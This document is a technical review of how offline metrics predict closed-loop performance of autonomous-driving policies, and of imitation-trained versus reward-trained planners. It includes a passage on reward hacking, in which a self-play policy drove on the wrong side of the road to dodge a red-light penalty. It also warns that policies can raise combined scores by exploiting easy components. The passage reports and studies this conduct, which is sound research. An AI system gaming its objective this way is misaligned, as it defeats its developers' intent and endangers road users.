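The 2018 driving test was simple by later standards. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) repeated the comparison on 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 kilometres. They tested 82 variants of TransFuser, an imitation-trained policy that uses a camera and a laser scanner. The variants differed in network type, inputs and length of training. In some, they switched off 10 to 30 per cent of the units at random to obtain weaker drivers. Their main measure was CARLA's Driving Score, the share of the route completed multiplied by penalties for infractions.

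The two measures that had done well in 2018 did worse here. The left-straight-right count correlated at 0.22 with the Driving Score, and the relative-error count at 0.56. Aich and colleagues attribute the difference to the easier conditions of the earlier study. The comparison is inexact because the earlier figures were based on success rates and steering-only networks.

They propose giving more weight to frames on which the policy is uncertain. They run the network several times on the same frame, each time with a random part of it switched off, and take the variance u of its outputs. The score is then an average of

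u^c × error

over all frames, where c is a chosen power, and the final version combines several error types. An uneventful stretch of straight road counts for little, while a confusing junction counts for a lot. This score reached a correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.61 for the best earlier measure. When they estimated the uncertainty from several separately trained networks, the figure was 0.80.

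The result doesn't seem to depend on each network using its own weights, which could let a network lower its score by being confidently wrong. When Aich and colleagues applied the weights from one fixed network to all the others, they obtained correlations of 0.67 and 0.73 with two different choices of fixed network. But a correlation of 0.69 means that the score accounts for slightly less than half of the variation in driving quality (0.69² ≈ 0.48). A stricter test would use new policies that were not used to choose the power and the mix of errors.

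They also drove small real vehicles, which were remote-controlled models and robots. On an indoor course with traffic lights and moving toys as obstacles, the uncertainty-weighted error had the highest correlation with every driving measure. On a pedestrian plaza with uneven ground, five turns and three people crossing, it best predicted whether the vehicle finished the route, but plain action error better predicted the Driving Score. These tests add real physics and real cameras, but not ordinary road traffic.

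### NAVSIM's four simulated seconds

NAVSIM keeps the low cost of recorded data but scores the simulated outcome of each 4-second plan:

score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, and DAC is 1 if it stays on the drivable area. A clear violation of either makes the score zero. The rest is a weighted average of the safety margin to other road users (TTC, time to collision), comfort (C) and progress (EP), with weights of 5, 2 and 5. A plan that makes half the possible progress but is otherwise faultless scores (5 + 2 + 2.5)/12, or about 0.79.

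NAVSIM v2 also sets the score to zero for driving against traffic or through a red light, and it adds lane keeping and further comfort terms to the average. It ignores a violation if the human driver committed it too.

The second version also starts some tests away from the recorded path, using synthetic camera views prepared in advance. These starting points serve the same purpose as the side cameras in the 2018 study. The policy still plans only once from each point, so the test still takes little compute and is repeatable. But the developers choose the points before the policy drives, so the points can only approximate the positions that its own errors would lead to.

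In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared NAVSIM scores with Driving Scores on Bench2Drive's 220 CARLA routes. They collected published results for 15 methods, eight of which had complete scores on both benchmarks.

| Method | NAVSIM score | No at-fault collision (NC) | Progress (EP) | Bench2Drive Driving Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 |
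| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 |

The NAVSIM score correlates with the Driving Score at ρ = 0.90 (p = 0.002). Among its parts, progress has the highest correlation, at 0.83, followed by staying on the drivable area at 0.71, safety margin at 0.59 and avoiding collisions at 0.45. For displacement error, Wang and colleagues report a ρ of 0.36 for a different set of seven methods, but this is not statistically significant. The seven pairs of values they list actually give 0.14, which is also not significant.

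With eight methods, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation of 0.90 runs from roughly 0.55 to 0.98. So the NAVSIM score very probably helps predict closed-loop driving, and it ranks these methods much better than displacement error does, but the strength of the correlation is uncertain.

The ranking of the parts is even less certain. Leaving out SafeDrive raises the coefficient for avoiding collisions from 0.45 to about 0.67. Wang and colleagues also found that multiplying NC, DAC and EP predicts the models' ranking as well as the full formula does, but so do several other simple combinations, and eight data points are too few to show which is best. The same model's Bench2Drive score can differ by about 5 points between runs, which is more than the gap between some neighbours in the table.

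SafeDrive ranks third on NAVSIM and fifth in CARLA. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to excessive caution, which they say Bench2Drive penalizes when it leads to slow driving. Their own data fit this explanation poorly. SafeDrive has the third-highest progress score of the eight methods, above both methods that rank below it on NAVSIM but above it in CARLA. The version of the Driving Score they used also reports slow driving separately instead of deducting points for it. Caution may still cause problems in reactive traffic, for example if the car waits for a gap that never comes, but the published scores do not show that it does.

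The way the Driving Score is calculated also helps explain why progress predicts it so well. A collision with another vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6. A car that hits another vehicle and finishes the route can therefore score 60, while a car that stops halfway without a crash scores 50. An offline measure can predict this score well without predicting crashes well.

Five of the 15 methods have both a NAVSIM v2 score and a Driving Score. The correlation between the two scores (ρ) is 0.4, but it rises to 1 if SafeDrive is left out, so five methods are too few to judge the new formula.

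NAVSIM's original formula correlated less strongly with driving performance across the 82 TransFuser variants than across the eight published methods. Aich and colleagues computed it in CARLA, and its correlation with the Driving Score was no higher than the best earlier measure's 0.61. The eight published methods probably vary much more in driving quality than variants of a single design, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain.

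### Why the scores come apart on longer drives

Policies trained on NAVSIM can score near human level on it and still drive poorly in closed loop. In *BridgeSim*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the causes. Their simulator rebuilds recorded scenes from nuPlan, nuScenes and Waymo data and renders new camera images as the car moves. Other road users can repeat their recorded movements, respond to the car or behave adversarially. In 8-second drives through 421 scenes with replayed traffic, the human drivers' recorded paths scored 91 out of 100, while seven policies trained on NAVSIM scored between 26 and 52. Openpilot, which its developers had not trained for NAVSIM, scored 65, the highest of any unmodified policy.

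The first cause they name is changed sensor input. A policy trained on photographs receives rendered images, and its perception may fail before planning begins. To isolate this effect, Zhao and colleagues kept the car's movement fixed, changed only the images and measured the displacement error of the plans, which rose sharply. They then trained a second network to adjust the policy's internal image features so that both kinds of image produced similar features. This recovered much of the lost accuracy.

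They call the second cause objective mismatch, and consider it the more important one. A policy of this kind plans H steps ahead, here 4 seconds. In a closed-loop drive the car carries out only the first k steps and then plans again from wherever it has arrived. Let J_k be the expected return, as defined earlier, when the policy replans every k steps. Open-loop training and scoring amount to using J_H, as if the car followed each plan to its end while traffic ignored it. The mismatch is the difference

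J_k (policy trained for closed-loop driving, with the best k) − J_H (policy trained on open-loop data)

Measuring this directly would require training every policy a second time, so Zhao and colleagues used a substitute. Many of these policies propose several paths and choose one with a learned scoring network. The researchers compared that choice with the path that had the best true score in the simulator, for drives of 4, 8, 12 and 16 seconds. The difference in driving quality grew once the drives were longer than the 4-second plan.

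The correlation between open-loop and closed-loop scores changed at the same point. The open-loop score, calculated by applying NAVSIM v2's scoring rules to 4-second plans, predicted driving quality reasonably well over 4 seconds, but the correlation fell steeply as the drives grew longer. Some fall is unsurprising, because the two scores share most of their components and at 4 seconds cover the same stretch of time. The coefficients come from a family of about five policies, and with five points Pearson's coefficient must exceed about 0.88 to be distinguishable from zero at the 5 per cent level. A fall is believable, since errors have more time to build up on a longer drive, but its size is not well established.

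The split between the two causes is also less clean than their definitions imply. Whatever the feature adjustment fails to repair is counted under the second cause. The standard for comparison is a choice made with the simulator's true score, which a trained policy may be unable to match because it has to estimate the outcome.

Zhao and colleagues then built a remedy that needs no retraining of the policy. Besides adjusting the image features, it does the following at each decision:

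1. It estimates the NAVSIM v2 score of every proposed path, counting only the 4 seconds that the plan covers.
2. It compares the best new path with the unused remainder of the previous plan.
3. It switches only if the new path scores higher, which reduces rapid changes of mind between similar plans.

All three policies tested made large gains. In reactive traffic, RAP rose from 60 to 79 points, DiffusionDrive from 45 to 63, and DiffusionDriveV2 from 32 to 54. In adversarial traffic, they gained 14 to 20 points.

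However, the remedy selects paths with nearly the same formula that later grades the drive, so a better grade is partly built in. It also assumes an accurate map and good estimates of other road users' positions and speeds, which a camera-based policy would still have to obtain. For RAP in reactive traffic, choosing better among existing proposals raised the score for staying on the drivable area from 88.8 to 98.6 and route completion from 77.2 to 86.2, but raised the score for avoiding at-fault collisions only from 97.7 to 98.3.

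### Rare scenes and human judgement

Waymo, the robotaxi company, released the WOD-E2E dataset in 2025 to test policies in unusual situations. Each test scene is a critical moment from a longer recording of difficult driving, and the policy plans the next 5 seconds. Human raters gave some possible paths a score of up to 10. The policy's Rater Feedback Score depends largely on how close its plan is to these rated paths, so a safe plan can score well even if the recorded driver did something else.

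Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, checked whether displacement error and the Rater Feedback Score identify dangerous plans. In their method, FluidTest, annotators see the policy's plan beside the human driver's path and judge whether the plan adds a threat that the human's path did not have. Software agents then sort the threats into 32 categories, and people review the unclear cases. The test set has 151 WOD-E2E scenes and excludes those with an unclear future, a trivial constant-speed solution or bad camera data.

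| Planner | Average displacement error over 5 seconds | Plans with an added threat | Plans with an added collision threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 2.44 m | 65% | 17% |
| VMA | 2.46 m | 53% | 16% |
| RAP | 2.62 m | 51% | 9% |

Among the planners Sun and colleagues compared, the one with the smallest displacement error added threats most often. Larger errors tended to go with more threats within one planner's output, but this relation was weaker across different planners. Displacement error measures distance but not direction, and an error of half a metre towards a cyclist is worse than one of half a metre away.

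Of the plans with the highest Rater Feedback Scores, 40 per cent still contained an added threat. In one scene with a perfect 10, the human driver yielded to a cyclist on the left, while both the policy's plan and the top-rated reference path went ahead. In another, the human driver waited for the full 5 seconds, but the plan crept into the junction, where vehicles were crossing.

In this study, "threat" covers much more than likely crashes. It includes poor lane use and low-quality driving, and annotators were instructed to count plausible future risks, so the table lists collision threats separately. The three annotators from the research team agreed on about 79 per cent of scenes, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71, which measures agreement beyond chance. Two annotators from outside the team, who had less training, were less consistent. VMA is the team's own planner, and Poutine is their reconstruction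 of a published one.

Relative to chance, displacement error did better than Sun and colleagues' threat labels at finding scenes that were hard for both planners, RAP and Poutine, although they argue that their labels identify hard scenes more reliably. They found that 73 per cent of RAP's threat scenes were also threat scenes for Poutine, while the overlap for the worst 10 per cent of scenes by displacement error was 56 per cent. But their annotators had flagged about 80 of Poutine's 151 plans, so the threat scenes would overlap by about 53 per cent by chance, compared with 10 per cent for the scenes chosen by displacement error.

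FluidTest is itself an open-loop test, since people judge a single plan and the policy never drives. It shows that displacement error misses many plans that trained observers consider unsafe. Finding out how often those plans would lead to a crash, or how often the policy would correct them at its next decision, requires letting the policy drive.

### Where frame scores are useful

Closed-loop tests in CARLA take hours per model, and their results vary from run to run. Scoring a model on recorded frames takes a small fraction of that time and gives the same result when another laboratory repeats it. Recorded data also contain real sensor readings and road situations that are hard to build in a simulator, which Li and colleagues give as the main reason such data are popular. Even human labels can be quick to collect, since annotators in the FluidTest study needed only about 5 to 7 seconds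 per scene.

Frame tests are particularly good for finding faults in perception. When a car leaves the road in a closed-loop drive, the cause may be a misread image, a bad plan or an earlier drift that produced an unfamiliar view. Frame tests remove the drift by holding the car's path fixed. Zhao and colleagues used a fixed path to measure the effect of rendered images, and Li and colleagues used one when they added fog, rain and glare to VAD's images. Rain lowered the accuracy of VAD's road map from 47 to 13 per cent but hardly changed its plans. A tester who looked only at the plans would have missed both the damage to perception and the planner's limited use of perception.

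Breaking the average down by situation can also reveal differences between networks. Codevilla and colleagues compared how well three networks predicted, from real dashboard videos, whether the driver would accelerate, brake, or turn left or right. Overall accuracy ranged only from 78 to 83 per cent, but accuracy on turns ranged from 32 to 51 per cent.

Frame scores are also more dependable for comparing versions of one design. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 technical report in which a Waymo team found that, within one family of networks, open-loop error and closed-loop failures fell together in a regular way as training data and computing power grew. The pattern did not hold across families. A developer who doubles the training data can reasonably use open-loop error as an early sign of progress, but it is a poor basis for choosing between unrelated policies.

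### The limits of a correlation across published methods

Published methods are a selective sample, because researchers tend to publish policies that do well on some benchmark. The eight methods in the NAVSIM comparison also differ in their sensors, image networks and training data. Newer methods often improve several of these at once, which can raise both scores even if neither score helps predict the effect of a single change. A developer therefore can't tell from the correlation whether raising a particular policy's NAVSIM score will make it drive better.

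A score can rank existing policies well but stop doing so once developers train directly for it. DiffusionDriveV2, for example, adds reinforcement learning with an open-loop reward to DiffusionDrive. It scores higher than the original on NAVSIM, but in reactive traffic Zhao and colleagues measured 32 points for the new version and 45 for the old one.

The closed-loop score in these studies is also an average, which makes rare failures hard to measure. Suppose one policy crashes on 1 in 1,000 routes like those in Bench2Drive and another on 1 in 10,000. Over 220 routes, the first has about an 80 per cent chance of finishing without a crash and the second about 98 per cent. Most of the time neither would crash, so even an offline measure that predicted the Driving Score perfectly would not show which policy crashes less often.

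## Experiments comparing imitation-trained and reward-trained policies

To measure the effect of the training method, researchers can train similar networks by different methods and run them through the same scenarios, rather than compare published policies that differ in many ways. Few comparisons hold everything else equal, however. Reward-trained policies usually get far more training in simulation than imitation-trained ones, and many train in the same kind of simulated traffic used to test them.

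### Waymo's comparison on hard and ordinary driving

In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Lu, Fu and colleagues compared four training methods on more than 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco. They cut the recordings into 10-second segments and used 6.4 million for training and 10,000 for testing.

They had no direct measure of how rare a situation was, so they graded segments by difficulty instead. They trained a classifier to predict whether one of Waymo's own planners would crash, or nearly crash, when it drove a segment in simulation. They then ran the classifier on 4 million segments from a different period and built training and test sets from the hardest 1, 10 and 50 per cent. The hardest 1 per cent supplied about 1,200 test segments.

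The four methods were:

- Behaviour cloning.
- MGAIL, a form of closed-loop imitation. A second network learns to tell the policy's simulated driving from human driving, and training adjusts the policy to make the two harder to tell apart.
- SAC (soft actor-critic), which uses rewards alone. One network, the critic, estimates the return that follows each action, and another, the actor, learns to choose actions with high estimates.
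- BC-SAC, which combines SAC with behaviour cloning.

BC-SAC looks for the policy π that maximises

E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ] + λ E[ log π(a|s) ]

The first expectation is the discounted return when the policy drives in simulation. The second averages over recorded human states and actions, and it is high when the policy gives the human's action a high probability. The constant λ sets the weight of imitation. The policy learns from both terms in situations that the human drivers often met, and mostly from the reward in unfamiliar ones.

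The reward is the sum of two penalties:

R_collision = min(d − 1, 0)

R_off-road = −1 − e, limited to the range from −2 to 0

Here d is the distance to the nearest other vehicle and e is how far the car is past the road edge, both in metres; e is negative while the car is on the road. A car 0.4 metres from another vehicle and 3 metres inside the road edge receives −0.6. A car at least 1 metre from any other vehicle and at least 1 metre inside the road edge receives zero. The formula omits progress, lanes and traffic lights because Lu and colleagues relied on the imitation term to supply normal driving habits.

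The discount factor was 0.92. At the recordings' rate of 15 steps a second, a penalty would have a weight of about 0.29 if it were one second ahead and about 0.02 if it were three seconds ahead. The policy therefore mainly learned to avoid dangers that were already close.

All four methods did best when trained on the hardest tenth of segments. The table gives the percentage of test segments in which the versions trained this way collided or left the road at least once. Route progress is the distance covered on the ordinary test set, relative to the human driver's.

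| Method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | Ordinary driving | Route progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79 | 3.45 | 2.71 | 3.64 | 98% |
| MGAIL (closed-loop imitation) | 4.21 | 2.57 | 2.20 | 2.45 | 97% |
| SAC (reward only) | 4.33 | 4.11 | 3.66 | 5.60 | 71% |
| BC-SAC (combined) | 2.59 | 2.01 | 1.76 | 2.81 | 88% |

Lu and colleagues' main result is that BC-SAC failed on 38 per cent fewer of the hardest segments than closed-loop imitation, the stronger of the two imitation methods, and on 55 per cent fewer than behaviour cloning. BC-SAC failed on about 31 of the 1,200 segments and closed-loop imitation on about 51. Each figure is an average over three training runs, and the closed-loop imitation failure rate had a standard deviation of almost 1 percentage point between runs.

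On ordinary driving, closed-loop imitation had the lowest failure rate, at 2.45 per cent. The combined method's rate was 2.81 per cent, but the difference is about as large as the variation between runs. The difference was clearer when both methods trained on all the data instead of the hardest tenth, with rates of 2.48 per cent for closed-loop imitation and 3.35 per cent for the combined method. Reward training without imitation failed more than twice as often as closed-loop imitation.

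Comparisons within a column are safer than comparisons across columns, because the ordinary segments came from a separate collection. The combined method failed more often on those segments than on the hardest tenth, which would make little sense if the test sets differed only in difficulty.

Reward training also reduced how far the car drove. The combined method covered 88 per cent of the human's distance, and the reward-only method covered 71 per cent. A car that covers less ground in 10 seconds has fewer chances to hit something, so some of the safety gain may come from slower driving. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress restored much of the lost distance without a large rise in failures, but a large reward made driving worse.

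The choice of training data mattered about as much as the reward. A behaviour-cloned policy trained on all the data failed on 9.74 per cent of the hardest segments. Training on only the hardest tenth of the training segments cut this to 5.79 per cent, a 41 per cent reduction without any reward. Training on only the hardest 1 per cent brought the failure rate back up to 7.66 per cent, probably because too few examples remained for the policy to learn ordinary driving.

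### How the two methods failed

Lu and colleagues sorted a sample of failures by hand. The category counts add up to 40 for each method, so they show the mix of failures but not how often each method failed.

| Type of failure | MGAIL | BC-SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped an object while passing it | 16 | 8 |
| Drove into another vehicle | 8 | 7 |
| Left the road | 8 | 2 |
| Ran a red light and collided | 2 | 1 |
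| Entered another lane and collided | 0 | 7 |
| Replayed traffic hit the car | 6 | 15 |

Clipping and leaving the road, which the reward directly penalised, accounted for 24 of the 40 failures for closed-loop imitation and 10 of the failures for the combined method. Driving 5 centimetres too close to a parked car still looks very human, so an imitation method would not penalise it heavily. However, the combined method had seven collisions after entering another lane, and the reward had no term for lanes.

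In 15 of the combined policy's 40 failures, a replayed vehicle hit the policy's car after the car had left the human driver's path. This happened in only 6 of closed-loop imitation's failures. If the same proportions held on the hardest 1 per cent, excluding these collisions would reduce the failure rates to about 1.6 per cent for the combined policy and 3.6 per cent for closed-loop imitation. Log replay may therefore have understated the benefit of rewards. But some of these collisions could also happen on a real road. In one example, the reward-only policy slowed down in the middle of a junction and a vehicle hit it from behind.

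The methods shared the same recordings, the same simulator and similar networks, but a behaviour-cloning policy never drives during training. It also chose from a grid of 217 actions, while the combined method chose continuous ones. Perhaps most importantly, the test counted collisions and departures from the road, and the reward penalised the car for coming close to either. The imitation methods could learn to avoid these outcomes only from human driving.

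The study also doesn't isolate recovery from mistakes. Every test began in the human driver's recorded position, so a policy could fail less often because it made fewer early mistakes or because it corrected them better. The study's measure of difficulty is also only a proxy for rarity.

### Training by reward alone at large scale

SAC's weak results in 2022 suggested that reward-trained policies also needed human data. Later systems used no human data but trained on far more simulated driving, and they did much better. Many of them train by self-play, in which copies of the policy control several or all of the vehicles in a scene, so the surrounding traffic improves as the policy does. Developers also vary the reward weights between vehicles so that some drive cautiously and others take risks.

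Gigaflow, which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the best-known example. It trained on synthetic maps derived from CARLA, using the positions of other road users instead of camera images. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) reports that Gigaflow covered more than 3 million simulated kilometres per collision or departure from the road in long drives among copies of itself, where every driver had learned the same habits. Gigaflow also scored 93.8 on nuPlan's standard validation scenarios (Val14) with reactive traffic, without training on nuPlan's maps.

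In *TerraZero* (2026), Wu, Rangesh and colleagues combined real map geometry with generated traffic, including construction zones, groups of crashed vehicles and jaywalking pedestrians. The policy learned from rewards alone. They tested it on Val14 and on InterPlan, whose developers rewrote nuPlan scenes to include unusual situations, such as accident sites and overtaking with oncoming traffic. Both tests use nuPlan's closed-loop score.

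| Planner | Method | Val14, reactive traffic | InterPlan, 80 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 82.7 | 25.8 |
| FlowDrive | Imitation | 85.4 | 37.0 |
| FlowDrive with rule-based scoring | Imitation and rules | 93.0 | 44.1 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.1 | 42 |
| SPDM with 60 candidate paths | Rules | 91.6 | 63.7 |
| TerraZero | Reward | 94.2 | 70.9 |

Whether reward training appears to help most in rare situations depends on which imitation planner TerraZero is compared with. The gap between TerraZero and FlowDrive is 9 points on ordinary scenarios and 34 on unusual ones. Flow Planner, another imitation planner, trails TerraZero by 11 points on ordinary scenarios and about 10 on unusual ones. It scored 83.3 on Val14 and 61.8 on a larger InterPlan set of 335 scenarios, where TerraZero scored 71.3.

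The training scenes weren't comparable either. Wu and colleagues point out that InterPlan's situations resemble scenes TerraZero had practised, whereas the imitation planners learned from human recordings, in which such scenes are rare. The result is good evidence that a developer who can anticipate a type of rare situation can train for it by generating many examples, but weaker evidence about situations that nobody thought to generate.

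TerraZero's remaining weakness on InterPlan was progress along the route. On the larger set of 335 scenarios, it scored 67.1 for progress and 95.5 for avoiding at-fault collisions, the latter equivalent to failing about 15 scenarios.

*SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach by training vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists together, each with their own physics and rewards. The resulting policy also outscored all the planners it was compared with on InterPlan. In a controlled comparison, it did substantially better than a version trained only with vehicles, especially in scenes with many interactions. Both versions learned from rewards, so the difference came from the traffic they trained with.

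### Practice in the test's own traffic

He, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DriveZero*, a report from the carmaker Xiaomi, trained a reward-only planner called DriveRL on scenes from nuPlan. At each step its reward is

r = h + (1 − d)(g + q₁q₂…q₆ / 110)

where h is a penalty for a serious event such as a collision, d is 1 if such an event has ended the drive and 0 otherwise, and g is a one-time bonus for reaching the goal. The six q terms are scores between 0 and 1 for safety, rule compliance and comfort. Multiplying them means that a zero on any one removes the driving reward for that step, so the policy can't make up for a dangerous gap by driving smoothly.

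On Val14, DriveRL scored 95.2 with log replay and 94.3 with reactive traffic. On a harder selection of 272 scenarios with reactive traffic, it scored 89.2, against 70.4 for Flow Planner. It also scored higher than a replay of the human driver's path, but that replay is easy to beat with reactive traffic because it can't respond when the traffic behaves differently.

DriveRL trained on about 330 years of simulated driving (2,400 rounds of 110 steps in each of 196,608 parallel worlds), while nuPlan's human recordings last about 53 days. The training took 21 hours on 96 GPUs, so being able to generate this much practice is a real advantage of the method. But we can't tell from this comparison whether rewards are a better training signal than human examples for the same amount of experience.

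The training traffic also differed. Half of DriveRL's training scenes used log replay, and the other half used IDM, the car-following rules that also control nuPlan's reactive traffic. The imitation planners learned from the behaviour of real traffic and first encountered IDM vehicles in the test. The Xiaomi team found that adding self-play to the training made little difference on nuPlan. They attribute this to the benchmark's rule-controlled traffic, in which interacting more naturally brings no advantage.

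Small score differences between these planners mean little, because the same planner can score differently in different papers. CaRL, another reward-trained planner, has a reactive Val14 score of 90.6 in Wu and colleagues' comparison and 93.1 in the Xiaomi report. That 2.5-point gap is several times larger than TerraZero's 0.4-point lead over Gigaflow.

### What policies learn from an incomplete reward

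Sisask and colleagues tried to build on Gigaflow's approach for a car they hope to run in Tartu, Estonia. They trained on a map of 436 kilometres of the city's lanes, with up to 32 policy-controlled vehicles in each scene. Reaching a waypoint added 0.25 points to a vehicle's reward. Colliding with another vehicle subtracted C(1 + 0.1v) points, where v is speed in metres per second and C varied between 0 and 1 from one vehicle to another. For the most cautious drivers, with C at 1, a crash at 10 metres per second subtracted 2 points, as much as eight waypoints added. Crossing the stop line at a red light subtracted up to 1 point.

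On three sets of CARLA routes, the network that was better at avoiding collisions had Driving Scores between 17 and 29, while Gigaflow's were between 92 and 99. It hit other vehicles about as rarely as Gigaflow did. Its scores were lower mostly because it broke traffic rules and didn't finish routes.

The simulator represented a traffic light as a coloured line across the lane entering the junction. The line did not extend across the oncoming lane, so the policy sometimes drove around it on the wrong side of the road and avoided the penalty for running the light. This is reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high reward in a way its developers did not intend. A human driver would see at once that the manoeuvre is worse than running the light, but the reward formula did not penalise it.

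Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 110 red-light violations and attributed about 16 per cent to this trick. In the other 84 per cent, the car had already crossed the line when the light changed, which their training reward allowed but CARLA's scoring did not. As far as Sisask and colleagues know, Gigaflow's developers modelled traffic lights in much the same way, yet Gigaflow rarely ran red lights. A policy trained on a reward with a loophole therefore won't necessarily learn to exploit it.

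The reward also had no term for yielding at a stop line. To see what the policy had learned instead, the researchers set up 63 encounters between a vehicle on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line. The policy controlled both vehicles, and they never collided, but the vehicle on the main road gave way in 59 per cent of the encounters. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed the outcome in only one case.

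In self-play, any shared habit works if it prevents collisions, even one that breaks the traffic code. A human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait. Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policies relied too heavily on other vehicles' cooperation, and tests with other traffic support this. In some CARLA drives, the policy pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was approaching, both cars braked, and neither moved again. In 11 per cent of the failures they examined on Waymo's recorded scenes, the policy entered another vehicle's lane and that vehicle hit it.

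The policy showed a similar gap with pedestrians. It stopped in 39 per cent of cases when a pedestrian was waiting at a crosswalk. When the pedestrian was already walking, it drove across in front of them in 15 per cent of cases.

The comparison with Gigaflow was poorly matched. The new networks had about 600,000 parameters, a tenth of Gigaflow's, and each trained for 8 to 10 days on a single GPU, using a map of one city. More training might remove some of these faults, but it can't be relied on to teach a rule that affects neither the reward nor the behaviour of the other simulated drivers.

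### The same network with different training

The results so far mostly compare whole systems. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, kept the planner's network the same and changed how it learned. Training a large camera-based network directly with rewards takes too much computing time, so they divided the work into three stages:

1. A small teacher policy learned by self-play and rewards, using exact positions instead of images.
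2. The camera-based student drove in a simple simulator that draws vehicles as boxes. The teacher supplied the path it would have taken from each position the student reached, as in DAgger.
3. The researchers adjusted the student's image processing so that it worked on real photographs, and left its planning network unchanged.

They then tested the student in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that rebuilds real scenes with realistic images. Its main score runs from 0 to 100 and combines progress and driving quality.

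| Training in the simple simulator | Average HUGSIM score |
|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 18.6 |
| DAgger, with only one car controlled by the student | 30.1 |
| DAgger with self-play | 33.2 |

Letting the student drive during training accounts for 11.5 of the 14.6 points gained, and self-play for the other 3.1. The student never used a reward directly but imitated a teacher that had, so the experiment is better evidence for closed-loop practice than for rewards themselves. This fits the Waymo results, in which closed-loop imitation reduced the failure rate on the hardest segments from 5.79 to 4.21 per cent without a task reward.

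The advantage of self-play was smaller for DrivoR, a stronger planner that proposes 64 paths and selects one with a learned scoring network. DrivoR scored 35.7 after training on human driving and 38.5 after self-play. In HUGSIM's most extreme scenes, where other vehicles try to cause collisions, the human-trained version scored higher, 32.5 to 21.6.

Rowe and colleagues found that in these drives the human-trained version tended to drive fast and outrun its attackers, while the self-play version yielded and often got stuck. Across all scenes, the human-trained version collided at an average of 5.3 metres per second and the self-play version at 1.9, a difference of about seven times in kinetic energy. Rowe's team considers the faster style less safe. The collision speeds support this, but they don't show how often each version crashed, and a car that can't get past a hostile driver has also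 failed to handle the situation.

Imitation also improved with more varied data. A version of DrivoR that imitated human driving and also trained on simulated scenes from the SimScale project scored 38.1 in HUGSIM, almost the same as the self-play version. It scored 54.7 on NAVSIM v2's hard scenes, compared with 50.1 for the self-play version.

*DriveZero* compares human and reward-trained examples even more closely. The Xiaomi team trained a camera-based planner three times with the same images and network, changing only the paths it learned to produce. On NAVSIM, the planner scored 93.92 when trained on human paths and 93.61 when trained on paths from the reward-trained DriveRL. The score rose to 94.41 when the team also included DriveRL's paths to other destinations from the same starting point, such as a right turn where the human had gone straight.

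So the reward-trained teacher's paths were no better as examples than the human's. The teacher was useful because it could supply paths that no human had driven. But all three scores are within 1 point of each other, and NAVSIM tests only one planning decision per scene, so it would miss much of any benefit in longer drives.

### Adding rewards after imitation

When developers fine-tune an imitation-trained policy with rewards, they usually optimize an objective with one term for the expected reward and another that keeps the policy close to its starting point (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*).

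Many of these systems use group-relative optimisation, a technique from the training of language models. The policy proposes several plans for the same scene, and a formula or another network scores each one. The update for plan i depends on

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose three of four plans score 1 and the fourth causes a collision and scores 0. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives about +0.58 for each good plan and −1.73 for the bad one, so training makes the bad plan much less likely. If all four plans score 1, every difference from the average is zero and the policy learns nothing from the scene.

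On routine roads, nearly all plans score well, so most of the useful signal comes from difficult scenes. Scoring is also limited to the plans a policy proposes, and an imitation-trained policy tends to propose plans close to what human drivers did. If none of its plans swerves around a fallen ladder, scoring won't teach the policy to swerve. Developers therefore try to make the proposals more varied, or add recordings of human takeovers and recoveries.

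nuPlan gives a rough idea of the size of the gain. PlannerRFT, a diffusion-based planner that its developers fine-tuned with rewards in closed loop, scored 84.5 on Val14 with reactive traffic. Diffusion Planner, which uses imitation alone, scored 82.8. On the harder selection of scenarios, the scores were 72.2 and 69.2. These gains of 2 to 3 points are much smaller than DriveRL's lead over the same imitation planner, but DriveRL also differs in its network and its vastly greater practice.

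For camera-based policies, the evidence is harder to interpret because developers often use the NAVSIM score itself as the reward. A higher NAVSIM score after training then mostly shows that the training worked, and the gain may not carry over to reactive traffic, as with DiffusionDriveV2. Yang and colleagues warn that a policy can also raise a combined score by exploiting an easy component, without driving better overall.

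Their collection of published results has three fine-tuned policies with scores on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive:

| Policy | NAVSIM | Bench2Drive Driving Score | Bench2Drive routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvaDrive | 94.9 | 65.0 | 40% |
| DriveDPO | 90.0 | 62.0 | 31% |
| AutoVLA | 89.1 | 78.8 | 58% |

EvaDrive matches the human driver on NAVSIM but succeeds on fewer than half of the Bench2Drive routes. TakeVLA, which learned from human takeovers, has the highest Driving Score in the collection, 89.7, and succeeds on 74 per cent of routes. The policies differ in size, sensors and training data, and the collection doesn't list their scores before fine-tuning, so these results can't show how much the rewards contributed.

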